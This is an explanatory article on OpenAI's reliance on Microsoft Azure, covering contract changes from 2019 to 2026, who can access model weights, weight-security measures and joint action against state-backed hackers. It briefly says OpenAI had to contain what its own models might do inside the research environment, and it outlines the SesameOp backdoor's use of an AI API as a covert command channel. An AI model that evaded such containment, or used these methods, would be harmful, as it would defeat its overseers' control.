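# OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft Azure for model hosting and security

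## How OpenAI became tied to Azure and how the tie loosened, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI has trained and run its AI models mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2019. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, sells OpenAI's models to other businesses and uses them in its own products. The arrangement put OpenAI's most valuable property on machines that Microsoft ran, and it gave Microsoft a say in who else could supply OpenAI or sell its technology. The two companies rewrote the terms several times between 2024 and 2026. By late 2026 OpenAI was buying computing from Microsoft's main rivals and selling through them, though Azure was still its primary cloud. The contracts are not public, so outsiders know their terms only from the companies' announcements and Microsoft's financial filings.

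### Weights, clouds and tenants

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's consent. Serving a model means running it to answer users' requests, which requires a copy of the weights on the machines that run it. A company with many users therefore keeps copies in many data centers.

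A cloud provider such as Microsoft owns or leases the data centres, installs the computers, and runs the network and the software that divides the machines among customers. The customer brings its own programs, data and staff accounts. Each customer works inside a tenant, a separate area of the shared cloud with its own users and permissions. A customer can create a security risk by giving one of its accounts too many permissions, and a provider's mistake in the shared systems can expose a tenant even if the customer did nothing wrong.

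Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working on a single job, joined by very fast links. Few companies have the sites and electricity for such a machine, or can pay for it before they have much to sell. Microsoft and OpenAI announced their first large system in 2020. Microsoft (2023) described it as a top-five supercomputer, and the company later built several more for OpenAI.

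### Three ties, not one

News coverage often treats the relationship as one exclusive deal that ended in April 2026. It had three parts, which loosened at different times.

One part of the tie limited where OpenAI could buy computing. Under the strictest terms, it could buy only from Azure. Later, Microsoft held a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give it the chance to meet new computing needs before turning to another provider.

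Another part concerned where OpenAI's products could run and which clouds could sell them. Much of this depended on the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A stateless API answers each request without keeping context from earlier ones, while a stateful service keeps that context, which an AI agent needs to work on a long project.

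The remaining part was Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology. While the licence was exclusive, OpenAI could not grant the same rights to a competitor. Some terms also depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI (2019) described as a system able to master fields at the level of a world expert, and to master more of them than any one human.

| Date | Buying computing | Selling and serving products | Microsoft's licence |
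|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure exclusive | Microsoft the "preferred partner" for commercialising | OpenAI intends to license some technologies |
| January 2023 | Azure exclusive for research, API and products | API and products run on Azure | Microsoft uses the models across its own products |
| June 2024 | Oracle machines added as an extension of Azure | No change announced | No change announced |
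| January 2025 | Right of first refusal on new capacity | API exclusive to Azure | Rights continue through 2030 |
| October 2025 | No right of first refusal; $250 billion more of Azure | API exclusive to Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 |
| February 2026 | Amazon contract grows by $100 billion | Stateless API exclusive to Azure | No change |
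| April 2026 | Azure the primary cloud, not the only one | All products on any cloud; Azure ships first | Non-exclusive through 2032 |

### One cloud for everything, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI had been an Azure customer since 2016, according to Wieland (2019). On July 22, 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The companies agreed to develop new supercomputers together, and Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would "port its services" to Azure, which implies some of them had been running elsewhere.

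OpenAI made the 2019 deal because of the cost of computing. Greg Brockman, who wrote OpenAI's announcement, explained that increasingly powerful systems required a lot of capital. Building a product was the obvious way to raise it, but that would have changed the company's focus. OpenAI chose instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing it to market. The deal restricted where OpenAI bought computing more than how it sold its models. Microsoft gained a customer whose demands would lead it to improve Azure's large-scale systems, and it expected other developers to build on the result.

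The computing clause mattered far more once OpenAI's products succeeded. On January 23, 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment, following its investments in 2019 and 2021. OpenAI (2023) wrote that Azure would "remain" the exclusive provider for all its workloads across research, API and products. The 2023 agreement continued an exclusivity that was already more than three years old, but it now covered a larger business. OpenAI trained all of its models on Azure, and ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 2 ran there too.

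By then, customers could reach the models through OpenAI's own API or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and both ran on Azure. This was when OpenAI depended on Microsoft most. Microsoft supplied the machines for training and serving the models, and it also competed with OpenAI for customers.

### Capacity from elsewhere, 2024 and 2025

Oracle, the first outside supplier, came in through Microsoft. On June 11, 2024, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and OpenAI "to extend the Microsoft Azure AI platform" to Oracle's cloud and give OpenAI more capacity (Oracle, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to keep scaling. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then clarified that Oracle's machines would handle inference (serving) and "other needs", while all pre-training of the leading models, the long first stage of training, would stay on the supercomputers built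 with Microsoft.

Azure was still formally the exclusive cloud, and Oracle's hardware counted as part of it. But copies of some OpenAI models very probably sat in Oracle's data centres from this point on, because serving a model requires its weights to be present. This is an inference, as the announcement does not mention weights.

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft formally replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal and approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity of its own, "primarily for research and training of models" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also welcomed Stargate, a large programme of AI infrastructure for OpenAI, and reported that OpenAI had recently made a new, large Azure commitment, but it gave no figure for either. OpenAI's API still ran on Azure and remained exclusive to it, and the main terms of the contract would hold until it ended in 2030.

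In the summer of 2025 OpenAI also agreed to use Google's cloud to run its services, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft's right of first refusal was in force at the time. If it worked as Microsoft had described, Microsoft must have had the chance to supply this capacity and declined, though Microsoft and OpenAI's joint announcements do not mention this.

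Nine months after the January change, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as part of a larger settlement. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft supported the plan. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, 2025, Microsoft held a stake worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032, with separate terms for OpenAI's confidential research methods. It seems fairly clear that Microsoft gave OpenAI the freedom to choose its suppliers in exchange for a very large order and a longer licence, although neither company described the settlement as a trade.

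The selling rules loosened less, and in a rather intricate way:

- The API stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.
- OpenAI could develop products jointly with other companies, but if the result was an API product it had to stay on Azure.
- Products that did not work through the API could run on any cloud.
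- OpenAI could give US national security customers API access on any cloud.
- OpenAI could release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, if they met certain capability criteria.

OpenAI was now free to rent computers anywhere, but it could not use most of them to answer ordinary API requests. Within a week, on November 3, OpenAI (2025) announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The contract covered hundreds of thousands of chips, and OpenAI was to start using AWS immediately.

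### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon expanded the AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The industry now measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest once certain conditions were met. AWS also became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

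The main product in the deal was a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which OpenAI (2026) and Amazon would develop together and offer through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. The word "stateful" mattered legally as well as technically. OpenAI's October terms had referred only to "API exclusivity", but in a joint statement issued on the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI called Azure the exclusive cloud for *stateless* APIs. They added that any stateless calls arising from work with a third party, including Amazon, "would be hosted on Azure". An Amazon customer could thus buy an OpenAI service whose memory and tools ran on AWS while plain requests to the model went to Azure.

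It is hard to tell how strictly OpenAI's workloads were divided between Azure and AWS. The joint statement placed OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, on Azure, but according to the Amazon announcement, the Trainium capacity would support demand for Frontier. Both could be true if AWS ran some parts of the product and Azure others, but neither text explains the division. In March, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over the Amazon deal, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. Foley noted in April that Microsoft had not sued.

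On April 27, 2026, the companies amended their agreement to let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Foley took this last change to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

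OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary ...". In both companies' copies of the announcement, this condition qualifies only the promise to ship first, though Windows Central read it as a limit on OpenAI's use of other clouds. The wording is odd because, taken literally, it releases OpenAI from that promise only if Microsoft both cannot support the capabilities and chooses not to. The announcement also does not specify how long Azure's head start lasts, which affects how much it is worth to Microsoft.

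Foley thought the amendment seemed to officially approve what was already happening. That is right for computing, since OpenAI had not needed permission to rent from Amazon after October 2025. But the amendment did change how OpenAI's models could be sold. Until April, an ordinary API request had to run on Azure no matter who sold the service. Afterwards, a rival cloud could both sell the model and run it.

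### What each side wanted

OpenAI complained about access to customers as much as about capacity. A few days before the April announcement, a memo by Denise Dresser, its revenue chief, leaked to the press. According to Windows Central, she called the partnership with Microsoft "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She also described demand since the Amazon agreement as "frankly staggering". As the executive in charge of sales, Dresser was an interested party, and she gave no count of lost customers.

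Her point has some outside support. Large companies tend to keep their data and software with one main cloud, and moving them to use one supplier's model is slow and expensive. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, AWS head Matt Garman said that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were. Garman, like her, had a commercial interest in the claim, but Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried much the same about Google's customers. Altman's earlier complaint that Microsoft could not meet OpenAI's computing needs explains the Oracle deal and the end of the right of first refusal better than it explains the events of April 2026.

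Microsoft had less reason to defend exclusivity than it once did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models had lifted Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom, and that in return for giving it up, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them. Publicly, both companies spoke only of flexibility and certainty, but the analysts Foley interviewed suggested further motives. Wes Miller thought the change should help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its dependence on a single supplier of models while it worked with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

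On October 21, 2026, Google agreed to sell OpenAI's leading models and its Codex coding tools to Google Cloud customers, who could pay for them with money they had already committed to Google. The deal made Google the last of the three large American cloud providers to offer OpenAI's models, with general availability due within weeks, as Fried reported. OpenAI had agreed to buy computing from Google in a separate deal in summer 2025.

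### The size of what remains

OpenAI's commitments to Azure are still much larger than those to Amazon. The $250 billion commitment of October 2025 came on top of earlier ones, while the two AWS contracts total $138 billion. OpenAI has promised to make these purchases over many years, and the announcements do not specify how much it must spend each year. Foley reported that by the end of 2025 OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion.

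In the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, about 7 percent of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. The $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which Microsoft's filing does not list separately, so it overstates what OpenAI paid for Azure by an unknown amount. Microsoft had yet to collect $6.0 billion from OpenAI at the end of the year. This is not additional revenue, because Microsoft can record revenue before a customer pays. The year's revenue from OpenAI was about twice the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had invested in the company since 2019, out of $13.0 billion promised. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 25 percent, after dilution from OpenAI's later fundraising.

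Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI kept rising after OpenAI became free to use other cloud providers. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported at the end of October that Microsoft took in about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, close to 11 percent of its revenue, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. OpenAI's total demand for computing was evidently growing fast enough that Azure gained business even after losing its exclusivity.

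By 2026 Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, used an analysis of Microsoft's filings to put OpenAI's share of the company's AI revenue at around 70 percent. This is an outside estimate and depends on what counts as AI revenue. By the end of June 2026 Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and some for as long as twenty years. In its note on those leases, Microsoft does not link them to any one customer.

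## Where OpenAI's model weights are kept and who can reach them

For most of the partnership, OpenAI's model weights were stored on computers that Microsoft ran, and many copies still are. Who can read or copy them depends on both companies, which control different parts of the system. Microsoft runs the buildings, the hardware, the virtualisation software that splits one physical computer among several customers, and the service that checks who is signing in. OpenAI, as a tenant, decides which of its own staff and programs may open the files. Microsoft also has a licence to use the models in its own business, and for that purpose it runs copies that OpenAI does not manage.

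### What Microsoft controls as the operator

Companies keep some of their most valuable digital secrets offline, but model weights are useful only when they are online. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives two examples of offline protection: the master keys behind website certificates, which several people can hold in pieces, and the "cold wallets" that keep cryptocurrency off the internet. Model weights have to be decrypted and loaded onto machines before a user can get an answer or a researcher can continue training, so an intruder who takes over those machines may be able to take the weights too.

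Microsoft is responsible for the Azure machines that host OpenAI's models. It said on its security blog in March 2025 that AI models run as ordinary software inside virtual machines, and that Azure does not assume such software is safe. This protects Microsoft and its other customers from a harmful model. Protecting a customer from Microsoft, or from someone who has broken into Microsoft, is harder because the virtualisation software runs beneath the customer's programs and can normally read their memory.

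Microsoft's engineers also worked more closely with the models than a company that only rented out servers would. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in On With Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (2023) that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", mentioning low-level software tuning, tools and infrastructure. Nadella was arguing that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI, so he had reason to exaggerate Microsoft's role, but his description fits the companies' plan to build the supercomputers together.

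In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that model weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", or by attackers who abuse those workers' credentials. It also wanted to prevent flaws in a cloud provider's systems from letting someone in one tenant reach weights in another. OpenAI presented these as goals for the industry and did not name Microsoft, but Azure was its exclusive cloud at the time, so Microsoft was the operator it had most reason to think about. The word "unauthorized" leaves room for some of the operator's staff to have legitimate access. Neither company has published how many people at Microsoft have such access, if any do.

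### The access rules OpenAI sets as a tenant

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, June 2024) is the fullest public description of OpenAI's own controls. It covers the research supercomputers, where OpenAI trains models and keeps unreleased weights, but not the much larger number of machines that serve ChatGPT and the API.

The researcher signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Entra ID can run extra checks when a sign-in looks risky, and it detects unusual logins, which supplements OpenAI's own detection tools. This step depends completely on Microsoft. If an attacker could make Entra ID confirm a false identity, every later check would rely on that identity. Outsiders have since found serious flaws in the service.

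Once inside, the researcher works through Kubernetes, widely used open-source software that runs programs across many machines. OpenAI assigns permissions by role and tries to give each role only those its work requires. Other rules, applied before a program starts, limit its privileges and network access. For riskier tasks, OpenAI adds gVisor, which further isolates the program from the machine. OpenAI writes these rules itself and could apply much the same ones on another cloud. Microsoft provides the underlying hardware and virtualisation.

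The researcher still needs separate permission to reach the storage that holds the weights, and applies for it through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built. More than one person must approve the request, and the permission lapses after a set period unless someone renews it. OpenAI connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest narrow roles in place of broad ones, and people check its suggestions. This control depends less on Microsoft than any other in the design, because OpenAI's staff decide who gets access.

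Azure then enforces the access decision. The storage connects to OpenAI's environment through private links, which reduce its exposure to the internet. Anyone opening it needs "authentication and authorization through Azure", so this step also depends on Microsoft. AccessManager can stop an OpenAI employee from single-handedly granting a colleague access, but an intruder who could forge or grant permissions within Azure might be able to bypass AccessManager. This is an inference from the design, which OpenAI described only in outline.

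The files are also harder to copy out because OpenAI's research environment blocks outbound traffic except to destinations on an approved list. The private links help keep that list short, since their traffic does not need a route over the internet. OpenAI decides what goes on the list, although Microsoft owns the network. This restriction helps against a careless researcher or a hacker with a stolen account, but it would do little against someone who controlled the physical machines, because they would not need to send anything through OpenAI's network.

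OpenAI also protected the system that enforces these rules. Engineers needed approval from several people to change the deployed configuration, and automated checks restored the expected settings, usually several times a day. Internal and external teams simulated attacks, and an unnamed security consultancy tested the research environment. OpenAI did not publish the consultancy's findings, and it deliberately withheld the details of its detection systems. It also allowed exceptions to the rules when research required them, as long as other controls compensated. OpenAI's description is therefore a credible account of what it intended, but outsiders cannot tell how often it made exceptions or how well the controls worked.

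By August 2026, OpenAI thought the controls needed to be stricter. A July incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed weaknesses in how it contained models during research, and tests at about the same time suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for the company's more capable models, along with tighter limits on their access to networks and tools.

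OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18 with more detail:

- Programs that run code written by a model, or other untrusted code, must do so in more strongly isolated environments.
- A break-in at one program or supporting service should no longer be enough, on its own, to reach the internet or OpenAI's other internal networks.
- OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", meaning permissions that stay in place when nobody is using them.

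The last of these changes implies that some privileges were still permanent, even though OpenAI's 2024 design already made access to sensitive resources expire. In 2024 OpenAI wrote mostly about outsiders and employees who might steal a model. By 2026 it also had to consider what a model running inside the research environment might do. Many of the same barriers work against both threats, but OpenAI was still moving workloads to the new standard in August, and a significant number remained paused. Neither announcement changed Microsoft's role as operator of OpenAI's Azure machines.

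### What Microsoft may do with the weights as a licensee

Unlike a typical cloud provider, Microsoft has its own right to use much of what OpenAI's files contain. The October 2025 agreement divided OpenAI's technology into "research IP" and everything else, and set different end dates for Microsoft's rights to each.

OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". That definition excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for running finished models and fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose). Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these, and its rights to models and products run through 2032.

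The agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research IP, but for a shorter time, until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP included models intended only for internal use or research, so Microsoft had some rights even to models that OpenAI never meant to release. The wording is somewhat unclear, because it counts internal models as research IP and then excludes model weights from it. The exclusion begins with the words "Beyond that", so it most likely covers the weights of other models and leaves internal ones under the shorter term.

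The published summary of the April 2026 amendment does not mention research IP. If the AGI test no longer applies, as Foley concluded, 2030 may now be the only end date for the rights to that IP, unless the companies changed that date in an unpublished part of the contract.

Having the right to use a model is different from having a copy of it, and Nadella's public statements are often vague about the difference. In the 2023 interview, recorded days after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, Nadella told Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue if OpenAI disappeared, and that "we have everything". He listed people, computing and data, but did not mention weights. Microsoft's customers were worried that week, and he was trying to reassure them. His statement is good evidence that Microsoft had broad rights and could keep its products running, but weaker evidence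 that it had a copy of every model OpenAI had trained.

Nadella was more specific two years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Asked what level of access Microsoft had to OpenAI's programme to design its own chips, he replied "All of it", a quote that can mislead without that context. He then confirmed that consumer hardware was the only OpenAI technology Microsoft had no rights to, which matches the October 2025 terms.

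Discussing Excel, he told Patel that Microsoft was using its rights to the "GPT family" to build an agent into the core of its Office software, and that it planned to train OpenAI's models further on data that only Microsoft had. Further training changes a model's weights, so Microsoft needs a working copy of them to do it on its own systems. His account is the strongest public sign that Microsoft's engineers work with the weights directly, as well as sending requests to a model that OpenAI runs.

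According to Microsoft's technical documentation, when a business buys access to an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft hosts the model in its own environment, and the model does not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. A March 2025 Microsoft blog post adds that OpenAI cannot access these hosted models and that they have no connection back to OpenAI while they run. This separation is meant to assure customers that OpenAI cannot see their data. It also means that Azure has held at least two groups of copies of the weights, one in OpenAI's environment and one in Microsoft's. An approval process at OpenAI probably cannot control which Microsoft employees have access to Microsoft's copies.

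When Microsoft suspects abuse, authorised employees may view customers' prompts, but they must use secured workstations, look up requests individually and get a manager's temporary approval. Microsoft's account of these rules has no similar detail about access to the weights. Neither company has made public how OpenAI hands over a new model, how long before release it does so, whether Microsoft receives the internal models it has rights to, or what must happen to Microsoft's copies when the licence ends.

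### One request at three dates

The changing contracts affect customers such as an insurer that keeps its records on Amazon's cloud and wants one of OpenAI's leading models to summarise a claim.

In 2023 the insurer could not buy access to the OpenAI model from Amazon. It had to send the text out of Amazon's cloud, either to OpenAI's API or to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's machines held the weights in both cases, but OpenAI managed the copy used for its own API, while Microsoft managed the one used for the Azure service.

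By March 2026 OpenAI and Amazon had agreed to build a stateful service for AI agents, but Azure would still host stateless calls to the model, as *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* notes. An insurer's agent, for example, could run where the insurer keeps its records, but each call to the model would use weights on Microsoft's machines.

The one exception was Amazon, which had offered two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, since August 2025 (AWS, *OpenAI open weight models now in Amazon Bedrock and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, 2025). Those weights are public, so Amazon did not need to keep them secret. Amazon's data centres had probably begun to hold secret weights too, because OpenAI had been renting computers there for its own work since November 2025, but the secret weights were not yet available there for the insurer's request.

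In November 2026, Amazon can handle the insurer's whole request without Microsoft. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates the launch to September 8 and describes the model as running on Bedrock's own serving system, so the weights used to answer the insurer are on Amazon's machines. OpenAI does not manage this copy. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon deploys each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider cannot enter.

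The insurer's request now goes to Amazon instead of Microsoft. OpenAI still sells through Azure, so Amazon's copies of the weights are in addition to those on Azure. Google's agreement in October to sell OpenAI's models will add more copies if Google serves the models from its own data centres.

### Whether more clouds make the weights safer

Storing a model's weights on several clouds makes the model easier to keep available but raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each cloud has an independent 2 percent chance per year of a break-in that exposes the weights. The yearly risk is 2 percent with one cloud and 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent, with three. If each cloud also has an independent 2 percent chance of being out of service at a given moment, the chance that all three are out together is 0.02³, or eight in a million.

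The real figures are unknown, and the clouds are unlikely to be equally secure or fully independent. An attacker who got into OpenAI's own access system might reach copies at several providers at once. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* describes a team that protects weights "across multiple cloud environments", so at least part of that system now spans more than one provider.

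There are still security arguments for using more than one cloud provider. OpenAI can keep its most sensitive unreleased models with whichever provider protects them best, and a provider that may lose the business has more reason to meet OpenAI's security demands. If different models are stored in different clouds, a break-in at one won't necessarily expose them all. These benefits apply mainly to research models, which OpenAI can keep in a few places, and much less to a model sold through every large cloud.

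Security advice usually favours keeping fewer copies of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, recommends gathering all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. OpenAI's commercial expansion pushes it towards more copies and wider access. The number of cloud providers is only a rough guide to the number of copies, because one provider serving a popular model from dozens of data centres may hold more than three providers with a few sites each. However, every new provider adds another set of administrators, another set of management software and another company that an attacker can try to break into.

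Encryption could make the security of the weights depend less on the number of cloud providers. Under a measure OpenAI proposed in May 2024, an AI chip would first prove cryptographically that it was genuine and unaltered. The weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the chip, and only chips belonging to an authorised party could decrypt them. Someone who copied the files from a cloud's storage, or took over the computer around the chip, would get data they could not use. This was the first of six proposed measures. The others were better isolation of networks and tenants, stronger physical security at data centres, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continued research with overlapping safeguards.

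This approach is called confidential computing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how it uses hardware to shield memory from the underlying operating system and virtualisation software, which the cloud operator controls. OpenAI was cautious about its prospects because the versions for AI chips were only just reaching the market in 2024, and similar protections on ordinary processors had already proved flawed.

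The technology has since become easier to buy. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft had worked with Nvidia to develop confidential computing for AI chips, and that Azure offered it. Amazon (2026) advertised "zero operator access at the chip" when it began general sales of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in July, but it made that promise among others about customers' data and did not extend it to the stored weights. When OpenAI promised more encryption in August, it did not specify whether the weights stay protected while a model is running. OpenAI has also been recruiting for the work, and the role described in its *Hardware Platform Security Architect* job posting includes getting outside hardware partners to meet its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements".

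## Joint work against state-backed hackers and other hostile users

Hostile users can exploit OpenAI's models through an account without stealing the weights, so the controls that protect the stored weights don't stop them. OpenAI has to find these users among its ordinary customers, and Microsoft, which runs a large operation to track hackers, has helped. On February 14, 2024, the two companies announced that they had cut off five hacking groups with ties to four governments.

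### How the sharing works

Microsoft supplies threat intelligence, information about attackers' identities, tools and accounts that helps defenders recognise and stop them. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024) reports that the company tracked more than 300 groups, including 160 tied to states and 50 that use ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The groups' online identities and servers leave traces, and Microsoft's analysts and automated systems compare these to work out which belong together.

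Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure it already associated with a known group and passed it to OpenAI. OpenAI then searched its services for signs of the same group and closed the accounts it found. For example, an account might have signed in from a server the group had used to send fraudulent emails, though neither company has confirmed that they matched accounts this way. OpenAI's own investigators also use its models to follow up leads and study how attackers behave on the platform.

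Microsoft could probably have given this help even if OpenAI had rented its computers elsewhere, because it was tracking the hackers' infrastructure and did not need to see inside OpenAI's systems.

### The five groups

The names are Microsoft's labels. The table follows OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files.

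| Group | State | What it used OpenAI's services for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, fixing code, writing scripts, drafting likely phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, gathering public information on intelligence agencies, coding, researching ways to hide programs on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Help with app and web code, likely phishing content, researching how malware avoids detection |
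| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, understanding published software flaws, simple scripts, phishing drafts |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, help with scripts |

Microsoft tied Forest Blizzard to a unit of Russian military intelligence and thought the group's satellite research might relate to the war in Ukraine. Microsoft also reported that Crimson Sandstorm, which analysts connect to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, used a model to write one email pretending to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine. When it asked for help with code that might be malicious, the model declined.

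OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified. It concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and no especially new techniques.

OpenAI's conclusion about capabilities came from earlier tests of GPT-4, in which outside security experts helped it look for dangerous uses. OpenAI described the five groups' activity as "consistent with" those tests, but the summary at the top of its announcement presented the conclusion as a standalone finding, without that qualification. The groups' behaviour fits the conclusion, but a few hackers' requests are weak evidence of the most a model could do for a skilled attacker.

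On the same day Microsoft published four principles for dealing with state hackers, state-backed manipulation campaigns and the criminal syndicates it tracks:

- If Microsoft finds such a group using its own AI services, it will act against the group, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access.
- If the group is using another company's AI, Microsoft will promptly notify that company and share relevant data, so the company can check the finding and apply its own policies.
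- Microsoft will regularly exchange information with others about how these groups use AI.
- It will inform the public about what it finds and does, "as appropriate".

The second principle matches what Microsoft did for OpenAI, but it applies to any AI provider. Under its terms, OpenAI did not need an exclusive Azure contract to get these warnings. But the principles are company policy, and Microsoft alone decides when a warning is due.

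### What the companies left out

Neither company disclosed how many accounts OpenAI closed. The five groups could have used five accounts or several hundred, so readers cannot judge the scale of the use. The companies also did not explain how they matched accounts to groups or how sure they were of each match. They had good reason to withhold these details, which hackers could use to avoid being caught again, but outsiders have to take the attributions on trust.

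How long the hackers used the models is almost as unclear. Microsoft gave a period only for Salmon Typhoon, which it said used the models "throughout 2023". If that is accurate, a known Chinese hacking group had access for about a year. The companies may have been slow to notice, or watched the group for a time before acting.

Both companies also had a commercial interest in giving a reassuring account, because they were selling the models. Microsoft also used its post to mention a security product built on them. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, quoted Amit Yoran, head of the security company Tenable, who was not surprised that hackers were using language models: "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened".

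Closing accounts does not keep state-backed hackers out for long. They can register again under other names, switch to another company's model, or run an open-weight model that nobody can take away. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it would not stop every case of misuse. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that a growing number of groups seemed to use several AI models, and that an influence operation it had acted against before, probably Russian, had returned.

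Closing accounts probably slows attackers somewhat, and the investigations can reveal a good deal. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from those reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

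### SesameOp, a joint investigation

The best-documented joint case since 2024 involved hackers who used OpenAI's service but not its models. In July 2025, while investigating a break-in where the attackers had already been present for months, Microsoft's incident responders found a backdoor, a hidden program for controlling a computer remotely. They named it SesameOp. A backdoor often receives commands from a server that the attackers run, which defenders can block once they identify it. SesameOp instead received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI agents.

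Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes a backdoor that connected infected computers to OpenAI. It used the attackers' API key, a string that identifies a customer, to check the list of assistants in their account. A label in that list showed whether the computer should wait or collect an order. The backdoor fetched, decrypted and ran any order, then posted the encrypted result as a new message for the attackers to read. To a network administrator, the traffic would have looked like an ordinary program contacting OpenAI.

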